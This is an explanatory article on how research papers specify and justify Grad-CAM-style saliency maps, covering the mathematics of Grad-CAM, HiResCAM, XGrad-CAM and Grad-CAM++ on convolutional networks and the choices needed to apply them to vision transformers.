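# How papers report and justify saliency maps: what surveys of explanation-method use show

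## What a saliency map is and what a paper must say about it

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image-shaped array of scores that estimate how much each region of a picture mattered to a model's output. Researchers usually lay it over the picture as a translucent colour layer, with warm colours on the highest-scoring regions. Most saliency maps come from post hoc methods, which are applied to an already trained model without changing its architecture or training (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, *xAI-CV*, 2025). The best known of these methods is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image model. Researchers have since adapted it to vision transformers (ViTs).

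Papers often introduce such a heatmap with a sentence like "we use Grad-CAM to visualise our model". For a CNN, a reader can guess much of what the sentence omits, because the convention is to use the last convolutional layer and the score of the predicted class. These details affect the map. When Selvaraju and colleagues took the map from shallower layers, it located objects progressively worse, and when they left out the rectification step described below, the localisation error on a standard benchmark rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. There is no such convention for a ViT. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit of 175 papers, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style maps for one ordinary ViT, and the typical sentence does not specify which one was used.

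### Where the scores come from

The oldest family of post hoc methods uses gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly, so the gradient of the score for "cat" with respect to a pixel estimates how sensitive that score is to the pixel. Raw pixel gradients look noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that pixel-level methods also produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in an image containing both animals.

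Class activation mapping (CAM) works on feature maps instead of pixels. A feature map is the grid of activations that one channel of a convolutional layer produces. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, give the form that most methods of this family share:

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $h$ usually sets negative values to zero. The original CAM takes the weights from the classifier, which works only if the network averages each feature map to a single number just before the output. Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients, so it needs no special architecture. On networks built for CAM, the two methods agree up to a constant factor.

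Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. The simplest is occlusion, in which the researcher covers one patch of the image at a time and notes how far the class score falls. Unlike gradient methods, perturbation methods don't need access to the model's internals, and *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses this difference to classify methods. Occlusion is slow because each patch position requires another run of the model. The researcher must also choose settings such as the patch size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six patch sizes, from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels, and preferred 35×35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

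In ViTs, the scores can also come from attention weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to the updated representation of every other part. Some researchers plot the weights from the last layer. Others use attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers to approximate how information travels through the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification. *SAP-ViT* (2026) repeats a broader doubt about attention maps, which is that attention may show where the model routes information rather than what contributes to the prediction. Several newer methods therefore combine attention with gradients.

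Names for families of saliency methods are imprecise. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) classifies Grad-CAM as activation-based, while *Winsor-CAM* classifies it as gradient-based. Both labels fit because Grad-CAM multiplies activations by averaged gradients, but neither gives a reader enough information to recompute a map.

### The Grad-CAM procedure

To compute a Grad-CAM map for a CNN, one chooses a convolutional layer and a gradient target, the single number whose gradient the method takes. In classification, the target is normally $y^c$, the score for class $c$ before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model then runs forward on the image, and a backward pass computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation in the chosen layer.

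Next, the method averages the gradients of each channel over all positions. If $p$ numbers the $Z$ positions in the grid and $A_p^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, the weight of that channel for class $c$ is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

The method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

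$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. They argue that negative values probably belong to other objects in the image.

At this point the map is as coarse as the layer it came from, 14×14 in the last convolutional layers of the networks they used. Three cosmetic steps turn it into the familiar picture. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. It then rescales the values to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. Finally, it assigns colours and lays the result over the image.

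A layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid is enough to follow the arithmetic. The activations and gradients here are invented.

| Position | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
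| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients of channel 1 average 0.5 and those of channel 2 average −0.25. The top right position therefore gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The sum is −1 at the bottom left, because of channel 2, and 0 at the bottom right, where the two channels cancel. The ReLU sets both to zero, so they look the same in the heatmap. Without the ReLU, rescaling would give 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 0.33 in the bottom row, so the top right would appear at half strength instead of the quarter strength that the standard procedure gives.

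Rescaling also hides the absolute size of the gradients. If every gradient in the table were a hundred times smaller, the heatmap would be the same, so the same red in two heatmaps does not mean the same influence on the two outputs. The colours also need a legend, because their meaning can change even within one figure. In the first figure of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, red marks a high score for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks evidence for the class in the occlusion panels beside them.

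### Feature maps and patch tokens

The formulas require a layer in which position and channel have a clear meaning, and a CNN provides one. Each filter in a CNN slides across the image and records how strongly a small pattern is present at each place. Stacked layers combine small patterns into larger ones, so the last convolutional layers hold fairly abstract features, such as parts of objects. These layers also keep a rough spatial layout, because nearby pixels feed nearby activations. Selvaraju and colleagues chose them for both reasons.

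A ViT first cuts the image into squares. In the design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels. The common model ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches, so a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear projection turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, its patch token. The model puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the [CLS] token, which represents no part of the image and brings the total to 197 tokens. The model also adds a learned position vector to each token, because the sequence would otherwise not show where each patch came from.

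Twelve layers then process the sequence. In each layer, an attention step rebuilds every token as a weighted mixture of information from all 197 tokens, and a small network transforms each token separately. ViT-B/16 runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, and each head produces its own 197×197 table of weights. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the [CLS] token.

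A ViT differs from a CNN mainly in what its architecture guarantees. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that locality and two-dimensional neighbourhood structure are part of every CNN layer, while attention in a ViT is global from the start and the model has to learn spatial relations from data. The 196 patch tokens in a late layer keep their order, so software can arrange them in a 14×14 grid again, but each token's content may come from anywhere in the image. A ViT also has no single array that is the built-in counterpart of a CNN's feature map, and Eshghi and colleagues list patch tokens, class tokens, prompt tokens and attention matrices as substitutes in use.

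None of this is visible in the printed figure. ViT-B/16 and the older CNNs that Selvaraju and colleagues worked with both give 14×14 maps, and after interpolation these look like the same soft blobs over the same photograph.

### Specification, justification, role and faithfulness

A survey of papers that print saliency maps can cover three things that vary independently: whether the authors specify the procedure, whether they justify using it on their architecture, and what role the heatmap plays in their argument.

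A paper should specify a saliency map in enough detail for another researcher to recompute it. For a transformer, Wall and colleagues want authors to name the source tensor (the internal array from which they build the heatmap) and its layer. They also want authors to state the gradient target, how they treat [CLS] and any other token without a place in the image, which dimensions they average or sum over, including attention heads, and how they map the scores back to the image grid.

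*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (Shahi and Bagale, 2025) trains six CNNs and a ViT-B/16 to recognise pneumonia and makes Grad-CAM maps for both kinds of model. For the ViT, it takes the output of the last linear layer in the last transformer block, drops the [CLS] token and averages the gradients of the predicted class's score over the patch tokens. It then forms the weighted sum, applies the ReLU, arranges the result in a grid and enlarges it. This description is far more detailed than the typical sentence on a saliency map, but it leaves out a small detail, whether the score is taken before or after the softmax. This matters because a probability, and therefore its gradient, also depends on the scores of the other classes.

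A justification is a reason to think that a procedure makes sense for the model at hand, and a procedure can be clear enough to repeat without having that support. Shahi and Bagale justify their choice of layer in a subordinate clause, saying that it preserves spatially meaningful representations for all patches, but they don't derive or test this claim in their account of the method. A derivation or test would be useful because Wall and colleagues found that maps from the final layer of a standard ViT can be nearly blank when the weights are averages over patch tokens. The classifier uses only the [CLS] token, so the patch tokens at that depth no longer affect the score.

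The role of a heatmap is what the paper uses it for. Wall and colleagues distinguish visualisation, where the map only illustrates; pipeline use, where another part of the system takes the map as input, for example to decide which patches to mask; and quantitative analysis, where the authors compute numbers from the map. A vague description of the map is a bigger problem in the second and third cases, because a different map would change the system's output or the reported result. Shahi and Bagale use their maps for visualisation, by overlaying them on X-rays, and for quantitative analysis, by computing the share of the strongest 20% of activation that falls inside a fixed, approximate lung region. In their abstract, they state that the heatmaps "confirm" a focus on clinically relevant parts of the lung.

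Whether a map deserves that verb depends on its faithfulness, which a survey of descriptions, justifications and roles cannot measure. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned. A heatmap that falls on the lungs passes a test of localisation, meaning that it agrees with the regions people consider relevant, but the model's output may still depend on something else in the image. Eshghi and colleagues observe that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful. Wall and colleagues say that they judge only specification, since a paper may give a mathematically complete account of a poor explanation or a thin account of a plausible picture.

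Evidence about faithfulness has to come from intervening on the model or its input. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that a heatmap is useful for quick inspection, but finding out what a model relies on requires altering the image and running the model again. Selvaraju and colleagues used perturbation in 2016 to test Grad-CAM, comparing it with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. Grad-CAM agreed with the occlusion maps more than the other methods they tried, but still weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-gradient method.

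A faithful map may also reveal a flaw in the model. In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a CNN to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, the retrained model's accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement supports their reading of the heatmaps, although it does not show that each map was accurate in detail.

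## What the mathematics of Grad-CAM supports on convolutional networks

Selvaraju and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM equals the older CAM method on CNNs that end in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by one linear layer. On these networks, the map divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last feature maps. A paper that applies Grad-CAM to other CNNs can cite their experiments on several such networks, but the proof does not apply. On those networks, the map no longer divides the score exactly, and it can highlight positions that lower the score or have no effect on it.

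### Networks on which Grad-CAM equals CAM

With global average pooling and one linear layer, the score for class $c$ before the softmax is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} A_p^k$$

where $w_k^c$ is the learned weight of channel $k$ and $b^c$ is a constant, the bias. Each activation $A_p^k$ enters this sum once, with the factor $w_k^c/Z$, so its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

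The right-hand side does not depend on the position $p$, so averaging the gradient over positions leaves it unchanged. The Grad-CAM weight is therefore $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. CAM uses $w_k^c$ itself as the weight, so the two maps differ only by the factor $Z$, which disappears when software rescales the map. Selvaraju and colleagues give this proof in their appendix.

The map also has a direct meaning before the ReLU. If $M_p$ is its value at position $p$, then

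$$M_p = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_p^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{p=1}^{Z} M_p = y^c - b^c$$

Each value $M_p$ is the amount of the score that comes from position $p$. Setting every channel to zero at that position lowers the score by exactly $M_p$. The values are therefore faithful in a strict sense, although they describe positions in the last feature maps rather than pixels.

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end in this way. Citing the original paper is therefore sufficient mathematical justification for a heatmap from the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet. The proof does not extend to earlier layers, because further convolutions and nonlinear steps lie between them and the score. It also does not cover VGG-16 and AlexNet, which Selvaraju and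 colleagues used for much of their testing. Those networks have several fully connected layers after the last convolution, and a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every activation at every position.

### What averaging removes

Grad-CAM can assign its highest value to a position whose activation lowers the score. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, with activations $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 3$, and the score is $y = 2a_1 - a_2 = -1$. The gradient is 2 at the first position and −1 at the second, so its average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and produces the map (0.5, 1.5), which is higher at the second position even though the gradient there is negative.

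Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives (2, −3), and these values have the right signs and add up to the score. After the ReLU and rescaling, the printed Grad-CAM map shows nothing at the first position and full red at the second, while the map from the elementwise product shows the reverse.

In general, if $H_p$ is the elementwise product summed over channels, the two maps differ at position $p$ by

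$$M_p - H_p = \sum_k \left(\alpha_k^c - \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}\right) A_p^k$$

The difference between the two maps is larger where the local gradient is further from the channel's average and where activations are stronger. It is zero under global average pooling and may be small on other networks whose gradients vary little across positions. Both maps come from the same forward and backward pass, so an author can measure the difference with almost no extra computation.

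### HiResCAM and the networks its guarantee covers

Draelos and Carin proposed the elementwise product as a separate method, HiResCAM. They observe that in Grad-CAM each channel's weight can scale its feature map up or down or flip its sign, but cannot change the relative sizes of the values within the map, even when the gradients differ across positions.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only if the CNN ends in a single fully connected layer and the researcher takes the map from the last convolutional layer. Under these conditions, the gradient at each position is the weight that the network applies there. The network adds up the products of weight and activation to get the score, so a positive value in the map always marks a position that raised the score. Networks with global average pooling satisfy both conditions as a special case, and on them CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same picture.

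HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover CNNs with two or more fully connected layers, or maps from earlier layers. Draelos and Carin acknowledge this, and add that they know of no gradient-based method that is consistently class-specific and provably restricted to the locations the network uses for every CNN and layer. The guarantee therefore does not apply when a paper replaces Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on an unmodified VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers.

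Draelos and Carin tested how far averaging moves the map in practice. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, trained them on the 20 object classes of the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, and measured the distance between each explanation and the locations that the model used. HiResCAM scored zero on every class, which follows from the proof because its map is the reference. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. In examples from a chest CT model, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These examples are only suggestive, but a reader who saw only the Grad-CAM map could have concluded that the model was using the wrong organ.

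### XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Other researchers kept one weight per channel and looked for a better way to choose it. Fu and colleagues proposed XGrad-CAM in 2020 because they saw little theoretical reason for a plain average, according to Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *MetaCAM*. They chose weights to satisfy two axioms as closely as possible. Sensitivity requires a channel's total contribution to the map to equal the fall in the score when one removes that channel. Conservation requires all the values in the map to add up to the score. The resulting weight, as *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives it, is an average of the gradients in which stronger activations count for more:

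$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_p \frac{A_p^k}{\sum_q A_q^k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

In the example with two positions, this weight is (1 × 2 − 3 × 1)/4 = −0.25, and the map is (−0.25, −0.75). The values add up to −1, as conservation requires, and removing the only channel changes the score by the amount sensitivity requires. Yet the first position has a negative value even though it raises the score, and the ReLU sets the whole map to zero. Both axioms constrain totals, either for a channel or for the whole map, so a method can satisfy them and still assign evidence to the wrong positions. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that XGrad-CAM still depends on the reliability of gradients in deep layers.

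Grad-CAM++ uses second and third derivatives to give each position its own coefficient in the average. Its designers wanted better maps for images that contain several instances of an object. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, examined the formula that most implementations use. It sets the channel weight to

$$\sum_p \beta_p^k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}\right), \qquad \beta_p^k = \frac{1}{2 + \left(\sum_q A_q^k\right)\dfrac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}}$$

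If the second term in the denominator of $\beta_p^k$ is small, $\beta_p^k$ is close to ½ everywhere. Rescaling removes a constant factor, which leaves ordinary Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. For one sample image on a VGG-16, most coefficients were between 0.48 and 0.53, and a run over 10,000 images showed the same pattern.

Lerma and Lucas then darkened the parts of each image that a heatmap scored low and recorded the probability the network still gave the correct class. Over 4,219 images, the geometric mean of the ratios to Grad-CAM's probability showed a gain of 24% for Grad-CAM++ and 16% for the positive-gradient version. When the maps came from gradients of probabilities, the gains were 27% and 25%. Most of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ therefore comes from discarding negative gradients.

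The equivalence is approximate and rests on measurements made mainly on one architecture. The denominator sometimes comes close to zero, and the most extreme coefficients in the large run were about −1.4 million and 560,000. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of Grad-CAM++. The derivation tries to obtain a unique set of coefficients from far too few equations, and it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. Results on such tests can support the choice of Grad-CAM++, but its higher derivatives do not provide a theoretical justification.

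On networks with global average pooling, setting negative gradients to zero removes every channel with a negative weight, so the map no longer equals CAM or adds up to the score. Lerma and Lucas found implementations that make this change and still call the method Grad-CAM, so a reader may not know about it.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem of averaging on networks that ignore part of the image by construction. Their theorem concerns a small CNN with one convolutional layer, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set to zero all the linear weights that connect to the lower half of the pooled feature maps, and drew the remaining weights and the filters at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$.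 If the number of filters $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{GC}_{i,j}\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the image patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even at positions that do not affect the score.

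Two features of the set-up produce this result. Each channel has a single weight, so the weight derived from the visible half also applies to the half that the network doesn't use. In an untrained network, the weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the expected value is positive. The theorem therefore shows that the error can occur, but gives little indication of how large it is in a trained model.

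One experiment used a modified VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The model had no final pooling layer, and its first fully connected layer had weights fixed at zero for the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The model remained realistic, with 66.5% top-1 accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

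They then made two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. STACK-MIX joins slices of two photographs, and STACK-GEN consists of generated pictures of one animal on top of another. For each heatmap, they divided the norm (the root of the summed squares) of the values in the unseen region by the norm of the whole map. A uniform heatmap would score about 49 on the table's percentage scale, since the unseen region covers about a quarter of the image. The table also gives each method's result for the earlier two-position example.

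| Method | Factor applied to an activation | Map for the two-position example, before the ReLU | Unseen region, STACK-MIX | Unseen region, STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Channel's mean gradient | (0.5, 1.5) | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Mean gradient weighted by activation | (−0.25, −0.75) | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | (0.2, 0.6) | 28.8 | 28.5 |
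| HiResCAM | Gradient at the same position | (2, −3) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM puts less weight on the unseen region than a uniform map would, but it should put none there. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which compute channel weights without gradients by altering the input or the feature maps, scored 19.9 and 21.0 on STACK-MIX. Replacing gradients with perturbations therefore does not remove the fault, which lies in applying one weight to a whole feature map.

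HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is exactly zero wherever the mask cuts the connection. This holds even though the network has several fully connected layers, a case that Draelos and Carin's guarantee does not cover. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that HiResCAM's maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. Through the convolutions, pixels in the rest of the blank area influence feature-map positions higher up, and enlarging the map to the size of the image does not recover that influence. A map can therefore describe the feature map exactly and still mislead readers about which pixels influence the network.

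The network with a wall is artificial, since a normally trained CNN has no region that it is certain to ignore. Its artificial design also makes it a useful test, because the correct answer is known in advance. The same experiment would be impossible at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, which gives every position equal weight.

### Grad-CAM as an approximation of Shapley values

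More recent theory starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each player receives its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats each position in the feature map, with all its channels, as a player and the model's output score as the payoff.

Calculating the exact values would require a score for every subset of positions, and a 14×14 map has $2^{196}$ of them. Cai therefore replaces the score with its first-order Taylor approximation, a straight-line extrapolation from the actual activations. In that approximation, adding a position changes the score by the same amount whichever positions are already present. The Shapley value of position $p$ is then

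$$\phi_p = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_p^k}\,A_p^k$$

which is the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM replaces each gradient with its channel average and in general loses the Shapley property. It regains the property at the layer before global average pooling, where all the gradients within a channel are equal. Cai's theory thus arrives at the same boundary as the CAM identity.

Cai also argues for averaging. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while activations keep the spatial layout of the image more reliably, so an averaged weight preserves more of this spatial information. This is a reason Grad-CAM may work well in practice, but it does not imply that a highlighted position raised the score.

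The Shapley interpretation depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation. Most subsets leave out many positions, which moves the activations far from the point where the model's gradient was measured. Cai's ShapleyCAM adds a second-order correction for curvature. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet-50 and the layer before pooling, it scored 78.77 on a composite quality measure, compared with 78.64 for Grad-CAM and 48.77 for random channel weights. Such a small gain is unsurprising at that layer, because everything after it is linear except the softmax term in Cai's gradient target. Shapley values therefore give a clearer reason to use Grad-CAM on a ResNet, but they don't add any justification for using it elsewhere.

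### What the ReLU and the gradient target change

Even on networks with global average pooling, the map may not sum to exactly $y^c - b^c$ after the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the sum exceeds $y^c - b^c$ whenever any position counted against the class. The resulting heatmap can therefore show where evidence for a class lies, but not how much evidence there was against it. Cai argues that the ReLU belongs after the sum over channels, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have it, because only the sum represents a position's contribution. Methods that apply a ReLU earlier, to gradients or to individual products, discard negative terms that should have offset positive ones.

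The choice between a score and a probability as gradient target has a larger effect. If $p^c$ is the probability of class $c$ after the softmax, the chain rule gives

$$E^c_{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{j \neq c} p^j\,\big(E^c_{\text{pre}} - E^j_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $E_{\text{pre}}$ and $E_{\text{post}}$ are the maps before the ReLU, computed from scores and from probabilities. The map from a probability is a contrast: it subtracts the maps of the competing classes, each in proportion to that class's probability. In one of Cai's examples, an image with a cat and a dog, the score-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, and the probability-based map did not.

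This contrast makes the whole map close to zero when the model is very confident, because all the other probabilities are then close to zero. When a ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the score-based map highlighted the animal but the probability-based map did not. The CAM identity also holds only for the score. With a probability as target, the gradients under global average pooling are still equal at all positions, but they depend on the weights of every class, so the map no longer matches CAM.

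Scores also have a weakness, because the model's predictions do not determine them. Adding the same quantity $t$ to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that this still changes the gradients of the scores when $t$ depends on the image. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions but have different Grad-CAM maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network so that all its scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The change badly distorted the score-based heatmaps but did not affect the predictions or the probability-based heatmaps.

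Lerma and Lucas generally prefer to explain probabilities rather than pre-softmax scores, but they make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports instead that CAM-based methods tend to perform better when they explain probabilities. Neither choice is an error, but authors have to state which one they made. Citing Selvaraju and colleagues is not enough, because the citation implies the pre-softmax score, and Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM implementations that use probabilities.

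### The case for the original method

Selvaraju and colleagues described Grad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM and its channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. They did not claim a theorem for every network, but offered experiments as evidence that the generalisation was useful. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) write that CAM methods, including Grad-CAM, were engineered on the assumption of a linear path from feature maps to score through global average pooling. This is too strong for Grad-CAM, which was designed to work without that path and needs it only for the proof that it equals CAM.

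Grad-CAM localised objects well in tests by Selvaraju and colleagues. Using a VGG-16 and ImageNet images, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and compared it with the labelled object. Grad-CAM's top-1 error was 56.51%, slightly lower than the 57.20% for CAM, which needed a modified and retrained network with lower classification accuracy. CAM's top-5 error was slightly lower, at 45.14% compared with 46.41%. In a pointing test, which checks whether the hottest point falls on the object and also rewards rejecting absent classes, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and a competing method scored 60.30%.

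The human tests used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap by a fine-grained pixel-gradient image. Crowdsourced workers correctly named the class that a visualisation depicted in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 44.44% with the pixel-gradient image alone. Other workers compared the reliability of two networks on a scale from −2 to 2, and favoured the more accurate one by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with the pixel-gradient image. These results support adding Grad-CAM to a pixel-gradient method. The experiments did not test the plain heatmap that most readers know, so they are weaker evidence for it than a citation may suggest.

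Draelos and Carin reject this kind of evidence as a test of correctness. A model may recognise a train from the tracks or a boat from the water, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score badly on localisation. Kaczmarek and colleagues repeat the warning and extend it to tests in which people judge which class a map highlights. One result in the original paper suggests the same problem. Replacing each gradient with its absolute value reduced the localisation error by about 1.5 percentage points, even though this treats evidence against a class as evidence for it.

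Grad-CAM maps depart further from the model's actual computation than HiResCAM maps do, yet they did better in two tests by Draelos and Carin. On the modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM maps had a mean overlap of 31.8% with the labelled objects, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM maps. Draelos and Carin also collected 3,750 judgements from crowdworkers on 250 pairs of maps. The workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object in 18.

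Draelos and Carin conclude from this that only a proof can establish whether an explanation method is faithful to a type of model. That standard would rule out almost every heatmap from a network with a complicated final stage. Perturbation tests are a weaker alternative, since they do not assume that the model relies on the object. The original paper includes one such test for Grad-CAM on CNNs with several fully connected layers. It compares the Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, and the agreement was weak.

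## The choices needed to compute Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Computing Grad-CAM requires more decisions on a ViT than on a CNN, from the source tensor to the image grid. Wall and colleagues organise these decisions into a taxonomy, which they offer as a vocabulary for describing a procedure. They do not recommend any one combination.

### Six source tensors in one transformer block

The 12 layers (blocks) of ViT-B/16 have the same design. In the formulas below, [CLS] is token 0 and the $N = 196$ patches are tokens 1 to 196. A block first normalises each token separately by bringing its numbers to a common mean and spread, then applying a learned scale and offset to each channel.

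From each normalised token, each of the 12 heads computes a query, a key and a value, all vectors of 64 numbers. The head compares queries with keys to obtain its attention matrix $S^h$, then uses the matrix to mix the values:

$$S^h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^h (K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad O^h = S^h V^h$$

The entry $S^h_{ij}$ is the share of token $j$'s value in the new content of token $i$, and each row of $S^h$ adds up to 1. A linear layer merges the outputs $O^h$ of all heads, and the block adds the result to its input tokens. It then normalises this sum, passes each token through a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds the MLP's output to the sum.

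The taxonomy lists six arrays along this path that an author could use as the source tensor.

| Source tensor | Shape in ViT-B/16 | Content of one row |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised tokens before attention | 197 × 768 | One token as the heads receive it |
| Attention matrix | 12 heads of 197 × 197 | The weights with which one token draws on all tokens |
| Head output | 12 heads of 197 × 64 | The mixture of values that one token receives |
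| Normalised tokens before the MLP | 197 × 768 | One token after the attention step |
| MLP output | 197 × 768 | The change that the MLP makes to one token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | One token as the next block receives it |

Wall and colleagues leave out the sum between the attention step and the second normalisation because they consider it closer to an internal running total than to an activation map. However, the block output is a sum of the same kind.

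The normalised tokens before attention are a common choice, partly because the pytorch-grad-cam library uses them. Wall and colleagues point out that this tensor comes before attention mixes the patches in its own block. From the second block on, however, every token already contains information from other patches because of attention in earlier blocks, so a row of the tensor describes strictly one patch only in the first block. Wall and colleagues expect the later tensors in a block to be less faithful to the spatial layout, but they base this on the architecture and do not measure it.

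The attention matrix differs most from a CNN's feature maps because it has tokens on both axes and no channels, and its entries describe relations between tokens instead of visual features. An author who uses it has to say which row the heatmap shows.

### Weights, heads and the image grid

After choosing a tensor, the author selects one of the 12 layers or combines several, and chooses a gradient target. As with a CNN, the usual target for a classifier is the class score $y^c$, and the difference between scores and probabilities matters.

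The next choice concerns the channel weights. If $F_{ik}$ is channel $k$ of token $i$ in the source tensor, the taxonomy offers two ways to compute them:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad \alpha_k^{\text{CLS}} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{0k}}$$

With either set of weights, the score of patch $i$ is

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F_{ik}\Big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N$$

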